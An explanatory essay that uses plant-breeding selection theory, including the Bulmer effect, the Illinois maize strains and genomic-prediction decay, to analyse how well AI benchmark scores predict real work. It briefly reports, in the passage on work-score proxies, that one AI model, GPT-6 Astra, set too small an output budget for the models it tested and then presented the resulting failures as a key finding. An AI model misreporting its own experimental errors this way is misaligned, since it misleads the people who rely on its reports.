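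A benchmark can also be useful even if it looks unlike the company's work. Performance under drought predicted performance under low nitrogen, perhaps because both stresses cause plants to abort ears. Similarly, a benchmark of long research tasks might predict performance in software maintenance if models fail at both because they lose track of earlier instructions. That shared cause would be a reason to try the benchmark, but the company would still have to measure the correlation.

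A direct trial has its own weakness if the company's work varies as much as the Chilean seasons did. The formula that González-Ribot and colleagues use for heritability shows how to reduce this problem:

H = σg² / (σg² + σge²/e + σ²/(re))

Here σg² is the variance due to true average differences between lines, σge² is the variance due to interaction between line and environment, and σ² is the variance of the noise. There are e environments, with r plots per line in each.

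Suppose the three variances are 1, 2 and 2. Four plots in a single environment give a heritability of 0.29, while one plot in each of four environments gives 0.50. More plots in the same environment reduce only the noise, so heritability cannot exceed 0.33. A company with time to run 40 tasks on each model should therefore take ten from each of four projects rather than 40 from one.

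## Long-running selection programmes

A correlation that breeders measure at the start of a programme may weaken as the programme continues. Monneveux, Sanchez and Tiessen (2008), in *Future progress in drought tolerance in maize needs new secondary traits*, found this in maize from CIMMYT's drought programme, where selection on yield and the anthesis-silking interval (ASI) had succeeded early on. They crossed inbred lines from the seventh selection cycle of La Posta Sequía and the ninth cycle of the Drought Tolerant Population to make two-way and three-way hybrids, which they grew under normal irrigation and managed drought.

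CIMMYT's breeders had selected on ears per plant, grains per ear, anthesis-silking interval (ASI), leaf senescence and leaf rolling. In the hybrids, these traits correlated only weakly with yield, some no longer significantly, and the correlation for ASI had become much weaker. Mean grain weight, which was not in their drought index, correlated strongly with yield. Hybrids with heavier tassels yielded less.

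Monneveux and colleagues conclude that continued selection changed the relationship between yield and the secondary traits. They suggest selecting for bigger grains, smaller tassels and even more ears. They also recommend new crosses, because hybrids of three lines yielded more when two of the lines came from the Drought Tolerant Population than when only one did.

The results only partly fit the idea that a trait stops predicting yield once breeders have changed it. Chapman and Edmeades found that grain weight had not changed during selection in La Posta Sequía and Pool 26 Sequía, so the hybrids may well have kept more variation in it. Grain weight is also a component of yield, which accounts for some of its correlation with yield. Tassels, however, had lost branches in every cycle, and tassel weight still predicted yield.

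Selection may not be the only cause. Much of the earlier evidence for ASI came from inbred progenies under severe drought, and ASI's correlation with yield may be weaker in hybrids or in milder drought. The mechanisms below could all have contributed, and the hybrid trials cannot separate their effects.

### Less variation in the secondary trait

Suppose ASI has a genetic correlation of −0.6 with yield, and selection then halves the standard deviation of its true values. If each extra day of ASI still reduces yield by the same amount, the correlation weakens to −0.35, because ASI now accounts for less of the difference in yield between lines.

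The heritability of ASI falls too, because the measurement noise stays the same. With starting heritabilities of 0.5 for ASI and 0.4 for yield, the relative efficiency of selecting on ASI drops from 0.67 to 0.27. Breeders could reach this point quickly. At the 22% reduction per cycle that Chapman and Edmeades measured, three cycles would shorten a four-day interval to less than two days, which is within the error of a quick visual estimate.

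This mechanism affects any group of candidates that a selector has already narrowed down, whether or not they reproduce, and may contribute to the weak correlations among top AI models.

### The Bulmer effect

Selection also reduces genetic variance through the Bulmer effect, which reverses when selection stops. A plant with poor variants of some genes is selected only if it has good variants of others. Among the selected plants, good variants of some genes therefore tend to occur with poor variants of others, and the plants' total genetic values vary less than before.

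Dekkers, in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, gives the formula. When breeders keep every plant above a threshold, the variance of the measured trait among those plants falls by a fraction

k = i(i − x)

where i is the selection intensity and x is the threshold in standard deviations above the mean. If breeders select both parents on their own measurements, the variance of breeding values in the next generation is

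σ²(t+1) = ½(1 − k h²(t)) σ²(t) + ½ σ²(0)

Genetic variation among offspring has two parts. The first is the variation between families, which selection of the parents reduces. The second is the variation within families, which arises because each offspring gets a random half of each parent's genes. Selection does not change this second part as long as many genes affect the trait and none of them changes much in frequency.

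Dekkers works through a case in which breeders keep the best 5%, so i is 2.063, x is 1.645 and k is 0.86. The heritability is 0.5. The genetic variance starts at 100, falls to 78 after one generation and settles at 73. The gain per generation falls by about a fifth, from 14.6 units to 11.5. If the breeders then choose parents at random, the variance recovers to 87, 93 and 97 over the next three generations.

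*Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability* (Bulmer, 1974) extended the theory to genes that lie close together on a chromosome. Reproduction separates these genes less often, which changes the size of the effect.

The same process changes correlations. If breeders select on an index of yield and short ASI, a plant with a long ASI passes only if its yield is high. The selected plants therefore show a weaker link between short ASI and high yield than the population they came from. Itoh (1991), in *Changes in genetic correlations by index selection*, derived how much of this change appears in the offspring. For selection on a single trait with heritability h², its genetic correlation r with another trait becomes

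r′ = r √((1 − c)/(1 − c r²)), where c = ½ k h²

This moves the correlation towards zero but never changes its sign. Selecting on both traits with equal weights is more damaging because it always makes the correlation less favourable and can make a zero correlation negative. The table shows results from Itoh's equations for selection of the best 5%, with a heritability of 0.5 for each trait. The raw correlation is 0.5 in the first two rows and zero in the third.

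| Selection on | Genetic correlation before | After one cycle | After many cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ASI alone | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| High yield and short ASI | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Two unrelated traits | 0 | −0.12 | −0.15 |

The figures in the last column are approximate because they assume that the traits stay normally distributed. Even so, the Bulmer effect looks too small to explain the hybrid results by itself. It lowers a correlation of 0.6 by a fifth under strict selection, whereas Monneveux and colleagues found that some correlations were no longer significant.

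### Changing gene frequencies

Selection makes some gene variants more common, which can permanently change the correlation between two traits. If a gene has effects a and b on the two traits, and the variant that raises the first trait has frequency q, the gene contributes 2q(1 − q)ab to their genetic covariance. This contribution is largest when q = 0.5 and disappears when every plant has the same variant.

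Suppose two genes have effects of equal size. One has a variant that raises both the secondary trait and the target, with a frequency of 0.5. The other has a variant that raises the secondary trait but lowers the target, with a frequency of 0.2. The genes contribute 0.50 and −0.32 to the covariance between the two traits, which is therefore 0.18. Selecting on the secondary trait makes both variants more common. When their frequencies reach 0.8 and 0.5, the contributions are 0.32 and −0.50, and the covariance is −0.18. Further selection on the secondary trait then lowers the target, although neither gene's effects have changed.

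Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, simulated this situation with two further genes that each affected only one trait. After nine generations, selection on the first trait had lowered the second by 0.39 standard deviations, while selection on the second had raised the first by 0.38. They suspect that such unequal results in practice most often come from genes that have opposite effects on the two traits and frequencies other than 0.5.

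They also cite an experiment in which Falconer selected mice for growth on either rich or poor feed. Over the first four generations, the realised genetic correlation between growth on the two diets was 0.67 when calculated from one group and 0.65 from the other. Over the next nine generations, the estimates were 1.25 and −0.02. The estimate above 1 shows that sampling error was large, but the two estimates clearly no longer agreed. Correlations don't always change this much. When other researchers selected fruit flies for wing length or thorax length, the correlated responses agreed well with the correlation in the original population.

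### Neighbouring genes and shared genes

Two traits can be correlated because the same genes affect both (pleiotropy), or because a gene for one lies near a gene for the other, so that parents usually pass on both together (linkage). Correlation caused by linkage weakens over generations as chromosomes exchange segments.

The rate at which a correlation due to linkage decays depends on how close the genes are. If reproduction separates two genes in 10% of cases, 90% of their association survives each generation and 35% is left after ten generations. If it separates them in only 1% of cases, 90% is left after ten generations. A correlation due to pleiotropy does not decay in this way, though changing gene frequencies can still alter it.

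The best data on the difference come from a maize experiment at the University of Illinois, reviewed in *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007). In 1896, C.G. Hopkins began selecting one strain of maize for high protein in the kernel and another for low protein. After 70 generations of selection, researchers crossed the two strains and let the descendants mate at random. If linkage had caused the correlation between protein and starch, random mating should have weakened it.

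The correlation between protein and starch hardly changed with random mating. It was −0.95 just after the cross, −0.94 after four rounds of random mating and −0.92 in a separate study after seven. Random mating did weaken the links between DNA markers and protein. After four rounds, the share of markers with a significant link to protein in the inbred lines fell from more than half to about a fifth, and the average size of those links roughly halved. Most of the chromosome regions that affected protein also affected starch. The two traits therefore probably share many genes, although the experiment can't rule out separate genes that lie very close together.

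### Genomic predictions over several cycles

Genomic predictions lose accuracy as crossing separates markers from genes, and the Bulmer effect reduces accuracy further. *Response to genomic selection* (2012) gives a calculation for a prediction that has a correlation of 0.8 with true breeding value before selection begins. When breeders keep the best 5%, the correlation falls to 0.70 within a few generations and the gain per generation falls by 27%.

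Selection on predictions from markers loses 27% of its gain whatever the starting accuracy. When breeders select on the plants' or animals' own measurements instead, the loss is 7% at a heritability of 0.1 and 21% at 0.5. Marker predictions have no measurement noise, so selection acts fully on the genetic variation that the markers capture and uses it up faster. If both methods start with an accuracy of 0.5, selection on measurements ends up gaining 18% more per generation.

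Breeders can retrain the prediction model by measuring recent candidates and re-estimating the marker effects. *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection* (Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues, 2017) simulated 15 cycles of barley breeding with 1,000 candidates in each, and compared several ways of choosing 150 candidates per cycle to measure and add to the training data. In the long run, all of them performed about equally well and better than leaving the model unchanged. Training on the 764 most recent lines was slightly better than training on all the data, which eventually covered 2,864 lines. The harm from including old measurements seems to have slightly outweighed the benefit of having more data.

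*Optimizing the selection of quantitative traits in plant breeding using simulation* cites another simulation, in which breeders who never updated the training data could reach at most 62% of the greatest genetic potential. *Optimizing self-pollinated crop breeding employing genomic selection* found that even with updates, accuracy became very low after 10 to 12 cycles, mainly because strict selection among close relatives had left little genetic variation to predict. The paper suggests bringing in outside parents, much as Monneveux and colleagues recommend new crosses.

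Field results show a similar decline. *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces* describes a programme that trained its model on 419 lines from two traditional varieties, one German and one Austrian.

| Accuracy for biomass yield | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Retrained model | – | – | 0.52 | up to 0.72 |

The researchers tested only 28 to 70 lines at a time, so the standard errors are roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The original model's apparent recovery in the third cycle could easily be due to chance.

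Prediction accuracy can decline more slowly. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* cites a study of commercial pigs in which accuracy fell by 19% for growth traits and 41% for fitness traits between the first and ninth generations after training. *Model training across multiple breeding cycles significantly improves genomic prediction accuracy* (Auinger, Schönleben and colleagues, 2016) found that training on data from several cycles improved predictions in rye, as long as the cycles shared ancestors.

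A less accurate prediction can still be worth using because marker cycles are quick. At an accuracy of 0.30, a breeder gets 43% of the gain per cycle available at 0.69. *Rapid Cycling Genomic Selection in a Multiparental Tropical Maize Population* reports that yield at both Mexican test sites was highest in the fourth and last cycle.

### Traits that nobody selected

Repeated selection for one trait can do great harm to another, even when the two are weakly correlated. Suppose breeders select at an intensity of 1.4, both traits have a heritability of 0.5, and their genetic correlation is −0.2. The unselected trait falls by 0.14 standard deviations per cycle, which a single trial could easily miss. If the correlation and variances stay the same, it falls by 1.4 standard deviations over ten cycles.

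Wheat breeders face this problem with grain protein. High-yielding wheats tend to have a lower percentage of protein, partly because the extra grain is mostly starch, which dilutes the protein. *Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat* describes a programme in which three cycles of genomic selection raised yield by 12.3%, from 6.88 to 7.73 tonnes per hectare. If a wheat crop with 12% protein gained that much yield without storing any more protein per hectare, its protein content would fall to 10.7%.

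A breeder can't avoid the loss simply by selecting for protein percentage, since a line can have a high percentage just because it yields little. One remedy is to select lines with more protein than expected for their yield. The wheat programme also changed heading date, maturity and plant height without selecting for any of them, and the paper recommends predicting several traits together.

The Illinois high-protein strain shows the same conflict. Between generations 67 and 99, protein rose from 228 to 269 grams per kilogram of kernel, while starch fell from 327 to 234. Starch fell by 93 grams and protein rose by only 41, so protein did not simply replace starch. Selection for a higher percentage of protein can succeed partly by reducing everything else in the kernel, so a breeder who wants more protein per hectare has to measure that directly.

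The strains selected for oil could have led to the opposite mistake. In the first 70 generations, protein rose in both the high-oil and the low-oil strain. Someone who looked at only the high-oil strain might have concluded that selecting for high oil raises protein. But a simple correlated response would have moved protein in opposite directions in the two strains, so something else, such as a change in growing conditions, must have caused at least part of the rise.

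### A century of selection in Illinois

The Illinois experiment also shows how long a response to selection can last. Hopkins started all four strains (high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein) from one variety, Burr's White. In most generations the breeders analysed individual ears and kept about one in five. By 2005 they had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein, and neither strain had reached a limit. Oil had risen from 47 grams per kilogram to more than 220, and protein from 109 to about 270. After 61 generations, the strains were already outside the range of any unselected maize.

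The low strains stopped responding to selection after generation 76. Oil content can't fall below zero, and variation between ears shrank as the strains approached that limit. In the high strains, variation between ears grew, so the best fifth lay much further above the average. This helps to explain why the high-oil strain still gained 1.6 grams per generation after generation 59, compared with 2.2 in the first nine generations, although the realised heritability had fallen from 0.50 to 0.08.

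Dudley attributes the long response mainly to a large number of genes whose favourable variants were rare in Burr's White. Estimates at generation 90 were 69 genes for oil and 173 for protein, with favourable variants at frequencies of about 0.2 to 0.3. When selection makes a rare variant more common, genetic variance at first increases, because q(1 − q), where q is the variant's frequency, grows until q reaches 0.5. Dudley also finds evidence that genes modify each other's effects, so a variant with no effect in the original maize could become useful later. Walsh argues that new mutations were also necessary. The experiment can't show how much each contributed, particularly since it has only one strain for each direction and trait.

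The breeders also changed the environment by adding nitrogen fertiliser from generation 53, and the gain in the high-protein strain rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per generation. Dudley and colleagues suggested that the extra nitrogen let variants for high protein show their effects, so the breeders could select them.

Forecasts of the response to selection were poor. In *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize*, Leng (1961) checked 12 predictions made by extending past trends and found at least 9 seriously inaccurate. A formula for predicting the response did little better. Leng got a very accurate prediction for the high-oil strain by analysing the physical components of oil content, which suggests that knowing how a trait is changing can help more than a longer record of the trend.

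### Measuring the correlation again

Bohren and colleagues conclude that theory predicts correlated responses less well than direct ones, and that breeders would need new estimates in each generation to make predictions over many generations. For a secondary trait, this means measuring its heritability and its genetic correlation with yield in the population the breeder is about to select from. Retraining a genomic model serves the same purpose.

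A new estimate also goes out of date. At generation 65 of the Illinois experiment, researchers found significant genetic variance in all four strains and predicted that future gains would be similar to the average until then. The low strains stopped responding to selection about ten generations later.

A breeder needs about 110 lines from the original population and another 110 from the selected one to distinguish a raw correlation of −0.6 from one of −0.4 by two standard errors, and more lines to do the same for genetic correlations. Programmes that can't test that many lines every cycle could re-estimate the correlation every few cycles and keep some direct weight on yield in the meantime, which limits the damage if the secondary trait no longer predicts yield.

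Growing both sets of lines in the same drought trial would also help explain a weaker correlation. If each extra day of ASI reduces yield by the same amount in both populations but the selected lines vary less in ASI, the correlation has weakened because the trait is losing variation. If the correlation recovers after a few generations of random mating, the Bulmer effect was probably responsible. If it doesn't, changed gene frequencies or broken linkage are more likely, and the breeder would need DNA markers to tell them apart.

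All of this requires seed of the original population. When the Illinois researchers first grew different generations side by side, they had to leave out the early ones because no seed was available.

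## Observational records of benchmark scores

A breeder estimates a genetic correlation by growing a few hundred lines in designed trials. AI researchers mostly use public tables of existing models' benchmark scores. Models that do well on one benchmark in these tables tend to do well on others, but nobody designed the tables as samples. They mix very large models with very small ones, list near-copies as separate models, and include few measurements of real work.

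### One common factor

Researchers usually summarise such tables with factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities plus an error specific to that benchmark. The weights are called loadings. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variance and has no separate error term.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and all ten loadings were above 0.76. If the loadings were equal, any two of these benchmarks would correlate at 0.75.

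Other studies find a less dominant factor. The largest, Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), used 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used fewer models but more tasks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

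| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor, with 75% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the variance that the tasks share |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 tasks | Several separate skills |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | One large component, with about half the variance, and a borderline second one |

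The percentages are not directly comparable, and they depend heavily on how researchers process the scores. When Kearns rescaled the same scores with a logistic curve that allows for lucky guesses and the ceiling at 100%, the largest factor's share fell from 72% to 41%. The next two factors accounted for 37% and 14%.

The number of factors found also depends on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one early study found three factors and another only one, and attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities. For example, ten tests of written question-answering can't reveal a separate ability to operate a computer.

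Epoch's second component gives high weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The component is only borderline significant, and the analysis dates from the release of Gemini 3, so it covers none of today's leading models. Epoch also estimated each model's missing scores from those of the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

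A factor can therefore reflect who built a model as well as what the model can do.

### Larger models score higher on nearly everything

Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of model size and have nothing else in common. They will correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) across models of all sizes, but not at all among models of the same size. A buyer whose budget limits the choice to models of similar size would learn nothing about one benchmark from the other.

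Chapman and Edmeades found a strong correlation between the anthesis-silking interval and yield, but the correlation had a similar weakness because they pooled successive cycles of the same breeding programmes.

Kearns estimated how much of the correlation between tasks comes from model size. For each task, Kearns fitted a logistic curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), then calculated the correlations between tasks again, using only the part of each score that the curves did not explain. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

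Size accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but probably not most of it. It explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Even if it explained 52% on every task, size alone would produce correlations of only about 0.52, which is less than the observed average. Kearns describes the dominant factor as a proxy for size, but size explains only 47% of that factor's variance. The rescaling that reduced the factor's share from 72% to 41% also used no information about size.

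However, the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale, because one model with 7 billion parameters may have trained on ten times as much text as another of the same size. Such differences in training could explain some of the remaining correlation of 0.48, so it does not necessarily reflect a link between the abilities themselves.

Kearns also tested whether scores on 18 of the tasks can predict scores on the remaining one. Kearns fitted the prediction formulas to the models with the lowest 80% of scores on that task and tested them on the top 20%, which is roughly the kind of prediction a selector needs. Model size alone gave a mean squared error of 3.56. Principal components from the other tasks reduced it to 1.47, and Kearns's own factors, which take size into account, reduced it to 1.16. The difference between these two is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes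 from a single task. There is clearer evidence that scores on other tasks predict much better than size does.

Release date, like model size, affects how strongly benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although Epoch's notes on the analysis reverse these two figures. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases tend to correlate more strongly. For example, METR Time Horizons includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those two would rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

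Some of the pairs had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will show a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about once in 24 cases.

### Families of models

Many models in public tables are close relatives. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models descended from a single checkpoint, Qwen 2.5-7B, through further training or merging with other models. A table that includes all 143 contains much less independent evidence than a table of 143 unrelated models.

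For n models in equal families of m, the effective number for estimating a correlation is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between members of the same family on each of the two benchmarks. The formula assumes that the benchmarks are unrelated, so it helps a researcher judge whether an observed correlation could be chance. With 100 models in five families of 20, and correlations of 0.7 within families, the effective number is about 10. The standard error of the correlation is then about 0.3 instead of 0.1.

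Kearns reports that an earlier factor study by Ilić and Gignac reduced a table of 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns kept every model with complete scores and reports that all correlations between tasks are significant because the sample is so large. Many of the models are related, however, so the weakest correlation, 0.11, is less certain than the sample size suggests.

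Family structure can also create a correlation between traits that are unrelated within each family. Suppose a breeder pools two equally large maize families. Two traits are unrelated within each family, but one family's average is better on both by two within-family standard deviations. In the pooled population, the traits correlate at 0.5. The breeder can use this correlation to choose between the families, but not to choose plants within one. Similarly, if one developer's models are better at both coding and summarising, the two scores will correlate across the market even if they are unrelated among that developer's own models.

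Breeders can correct for family structure with pedigrees or DNA markers, and both now have AI counterparts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, which treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as the variant the model carries. PhyloLM then uses a standard measure of genetic distance to compare models. It needs only the models' outputs, so it can work even when developers don't disclose a model's ancestry.

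*Spanner* (2026) measures the relatedness of models from their weights. Its test set is lopsided, with 87 of the 117 models being versions of Qwen. The paper calculates confidence intervals by resampling the 34 whole lineages rather than individual models. Researchers who correlate benchmark scores could easily do the same.

Models from the same family also tend to fail on the same questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The question-by-question correlation between two models' accuracy averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. By the paper's estimate, the 17 models are worth fewer than three independent voters. Family membership is only part of the reason, because unrelated models also fail together on questions that are hard for all models.

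### Narrow ranges

A buyer rarely chooses from the whole table. The serious candidates are usually a few leading models with similar scores, and correlations are weaker in such a group. If a correlation is r across all models, and the candidates' scores have a fraction u of the original standard deviation, the correlation among the candidates is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

For normally distributed scores, the top 1% have about 0.3 of the original spread, so u = 0.3. With r = 0.9, the formula gives 0.27/0.51, or 0.53. It assumes a linear relationship with the same scatter everywhere.

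The benchmark is still worth using, but the possible gain is smaller. Selecting the best of ten models would gain 1.39 standard deviations in the target if the models came from the whole range, but only 0.42 in the same units if they came from the narrow group. A buyer comparing leading models should therefore use the lower correlation and not correct it up to 0.9.

Correlations between benchmarks fall even faster if the candidates are similar in general ability. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.75 because a common factor explains 75% of the variance in each. If the candidates' standard deviation on that factor is 0.3 times the original, its variance falls to 0.75 × 0.3², or about 0.07, while the other 0.25 is unchanged. The correlation drops to 0.21. One factor can therefore dominate a table of scores even if the leading models differ mainly in their particular strengths.

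*OmniVCBench* (2026) may contain an example of range restriction. It tests models on multiple-choice and written-answer questions from 1,080 biology papers. Scores on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.94 across all eleven models and at 0.96 among the seven with downloadable weights, but at only 0.21 among the four proprietary models. Range restriction could explain the whole drop only if the four models' scores had about 8% of the spread of all eleven. Chance is an equally good explanation, because a correlation of 0.21 from four models is compatible with almost any true value.

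Selecting models by their average score can turn a positive correlation between benchmarks negative. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.6 across all models correlate at about −0.19 among the tenth of models with the highest average on the two. The Bulmer effect in breeding begins with the same kind of negative correlation among the selected plants.

This matters because developers may release only models that did well in internal tests, a form of survivorship bias that Kearns raises as a problem for any statistics on published models. It also affects comparisons between the top models. When two models have nearly the same overall score, one that is ahead in some areas has to be behind in others, whatever the effect of training. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch index while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, but this does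 not by itself show that training for mathematics harms coding.

### Scores and real work

Hong's November 2026 test of six models is the most direct recent comparison of benchmark scores with performance on work tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now builds from 41 benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Hong's hand-graded work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

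A gap of this size does not show that the index is a poor guide. Suppose models' true scores on the work have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the index correlates with them at 0.9. The difference in true score between two models with the same index score then has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × 0.19), or about 9 points. With a correlation of 0.7, it is 15 points. Grading noise would increase both figures. A gap of 17 points would be fairly unusual at a correlation of 0.9 and ordinary at 0.7.

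Six models are also too few to estimate the correlation between the index and the work scores. If it were 0.5 across the six, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The comparison does show that two models can tie on the index and still differ on the work by enough to matter to an employer. In the previous round, by contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the work but were two points apart on the index.

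Work scores are also proxies, as the October round by Hong and colleagues illustrates. Models may meet the easy items on the grading list first, so a model that meets 65% of the items has not necessarily done 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small an output budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grading list could give credit for much of the write-up even though the write-up's main conclusion was wrong.

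Hong and colleagues also removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. This keeps the test informative about leading models, but the average then covers only work that AI still does badly. A company that needs many simple charts would want that task left in.

Other tests of work rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, written with 14 specialised data suppliers. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering, whereas Epoch's tasks favoured Fable 5.2. Both rankings can be right, just as two maize trials can favour different lines because one field is dry and the other is short of nitrogen. "Real work" covers more than one target trait, so a buyer has to ask which test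 is closest to the work it needs done.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark was first published, the best system's rate was 2.5%.

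Pass rates like these make differences between models look larger than average scores do. If the quality of a model's work varies normally from project to project, a rise of 0.38 standard deviations in average quality lifts the pass rate from 8.3% to 15.8%. A modest lead on a benchmark could therefore correspond to nearly twice as many finished projects. The pass rate is the better measure for a client who can only use finished projects, but a client willing to repair the AI's work may care more about average quality.

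*From Benchmarks to Skills* instead approximates real use by relating its skills to votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Broad abilities from earlier studies split into narrower skills, such as general language understanding and comprehension of long documents, which relate differently to the votes. A single general score hides these differences. But votes on short conversations are also a limited proxy for real work, and Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting by developers has distorted the site's rankings.

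### Safety scores that track capability

If scores on nearly every benchmark rise with general capability, scores on benchmarks meant to measure safety may do so too. Ren and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024) by taking the first principal component of ordinary benchmarks as a capability score for dozens of models and correlating it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model, which is the practice the title refers to.

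Suppose a safety benchmark correlates at 0.8 with capability. A new model that is 1.5 standard deviations more capable than the last should then score 1.2 standard deviations higher on the benchmark without any work on safety. Only a larger rise would be evidence of an improvement beyond the gain in capability.

Subtracting the score that capability predicts leaves a remainder that is much less reliable than the original score for comparing models. If capability and the safety score have a correlation of 0.8, capability explains 64% of the variance in the safety score and leaves 36%. If the safety benchmark has a reliability of 0.8, 20 of those 36 points are noise. The reliability of the remainder is therefore 16/36, or 0.44, even if capability is measured perfectly.

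Changing what the benchmark measures can work better. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues separated honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model treats as true, then checking whether it contradicts this under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a test that only counted true statements would have overstated their honesty.

The models in *Safetywashing* are now more than two years old, so the size of its correlations may not hold for current models. A correlation across the whole market also may not hold among one developer's release candidates. Capability and honesty could rise together from one generation to the next because developers work on both, yet conflict among versions of the same model, as they did in the selection-index example. Selecting the most capable version would then reduce honesty, even though the two are positively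 correlated in the public table.

### From correlation to selection

A company making a single choice among existing models can use coding scores if they predict performance in its work among models like those on its shortlist. It doesn't matter whether the two are correlated because they draw on a shared ability or because developers happen to work on both, but the reason becomes important once the choice influences how developers build the next models.

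Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so anything that improves a model on one task improves it on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each, which they do because customers want models that can do everything.

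The effect of selecting models by one score depends on why the scores correlate. Suppose coding and writing scores correlate at 0.8 because developers with more money spend more on both. If buyers begin to choose models by coding scores alone, developers have a reason to move money from writing to coding. Coding scores will then rise while writing stalls or gets worse, and buyers could not have predicted this from the earlier scores alone. If the scores correlate because both depend on a single ability, writing should improve along with coding.

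Epoch considers its second component slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch suggests testing whether the general factor also predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for. Outsiders would have difficulty choosing such a benchmark because they don't know what the models were trained on.

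Even a successful prediction on such a benchmark would be a correlation across existing models. Breeders had the same problem with leaf chlorophyll on nitrogen-poor soil, and Lafitte and Edmeades addressed it with a divergent selection experiment. The equivalent for AI is to select or train models on one score, leave a comparison group alone, and measure the other scores in both groups.

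## Controlled selection experiments in AI

AI researchers have run several experiments that select on a proxy score and then measure the target. In some, they choose training data by testing small models, then train larger models on every option to see which was best. In others, a program picks the highest-scoring of many answers, and a more reliable judge grades the pick. One advantage over most field trials is that the researchers also know how the rejected candidates would have done.

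### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

A developer choosing a mixture of training text usually can't afford to train a large model on each option. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on every option at a modest scale to find out how well small models predict the best mixture for a larger one. They used 25 mixtures, which they call recipes, and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each combination from three random starts, for a total of 1,050 models, and scored each model by its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

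Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 possible pairs of recipes in which the recipe that won at the small size also won at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 50%, and models with 150 million parameters gave about 80%.

If the small and large scores are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ, then

decision accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 80% therefore means a correlation of sin(0.3π), or 0.81. This correlation already includes the noise in the small runs, so it replaces both the true correlation and the square root of reliability in the formula for the gain. The selection intensity for the best of 25 is 1.97, so choosing by the small models should gain 1.97 × 0.81, or 1.59 standard deviations of the recipes' large-model scores.

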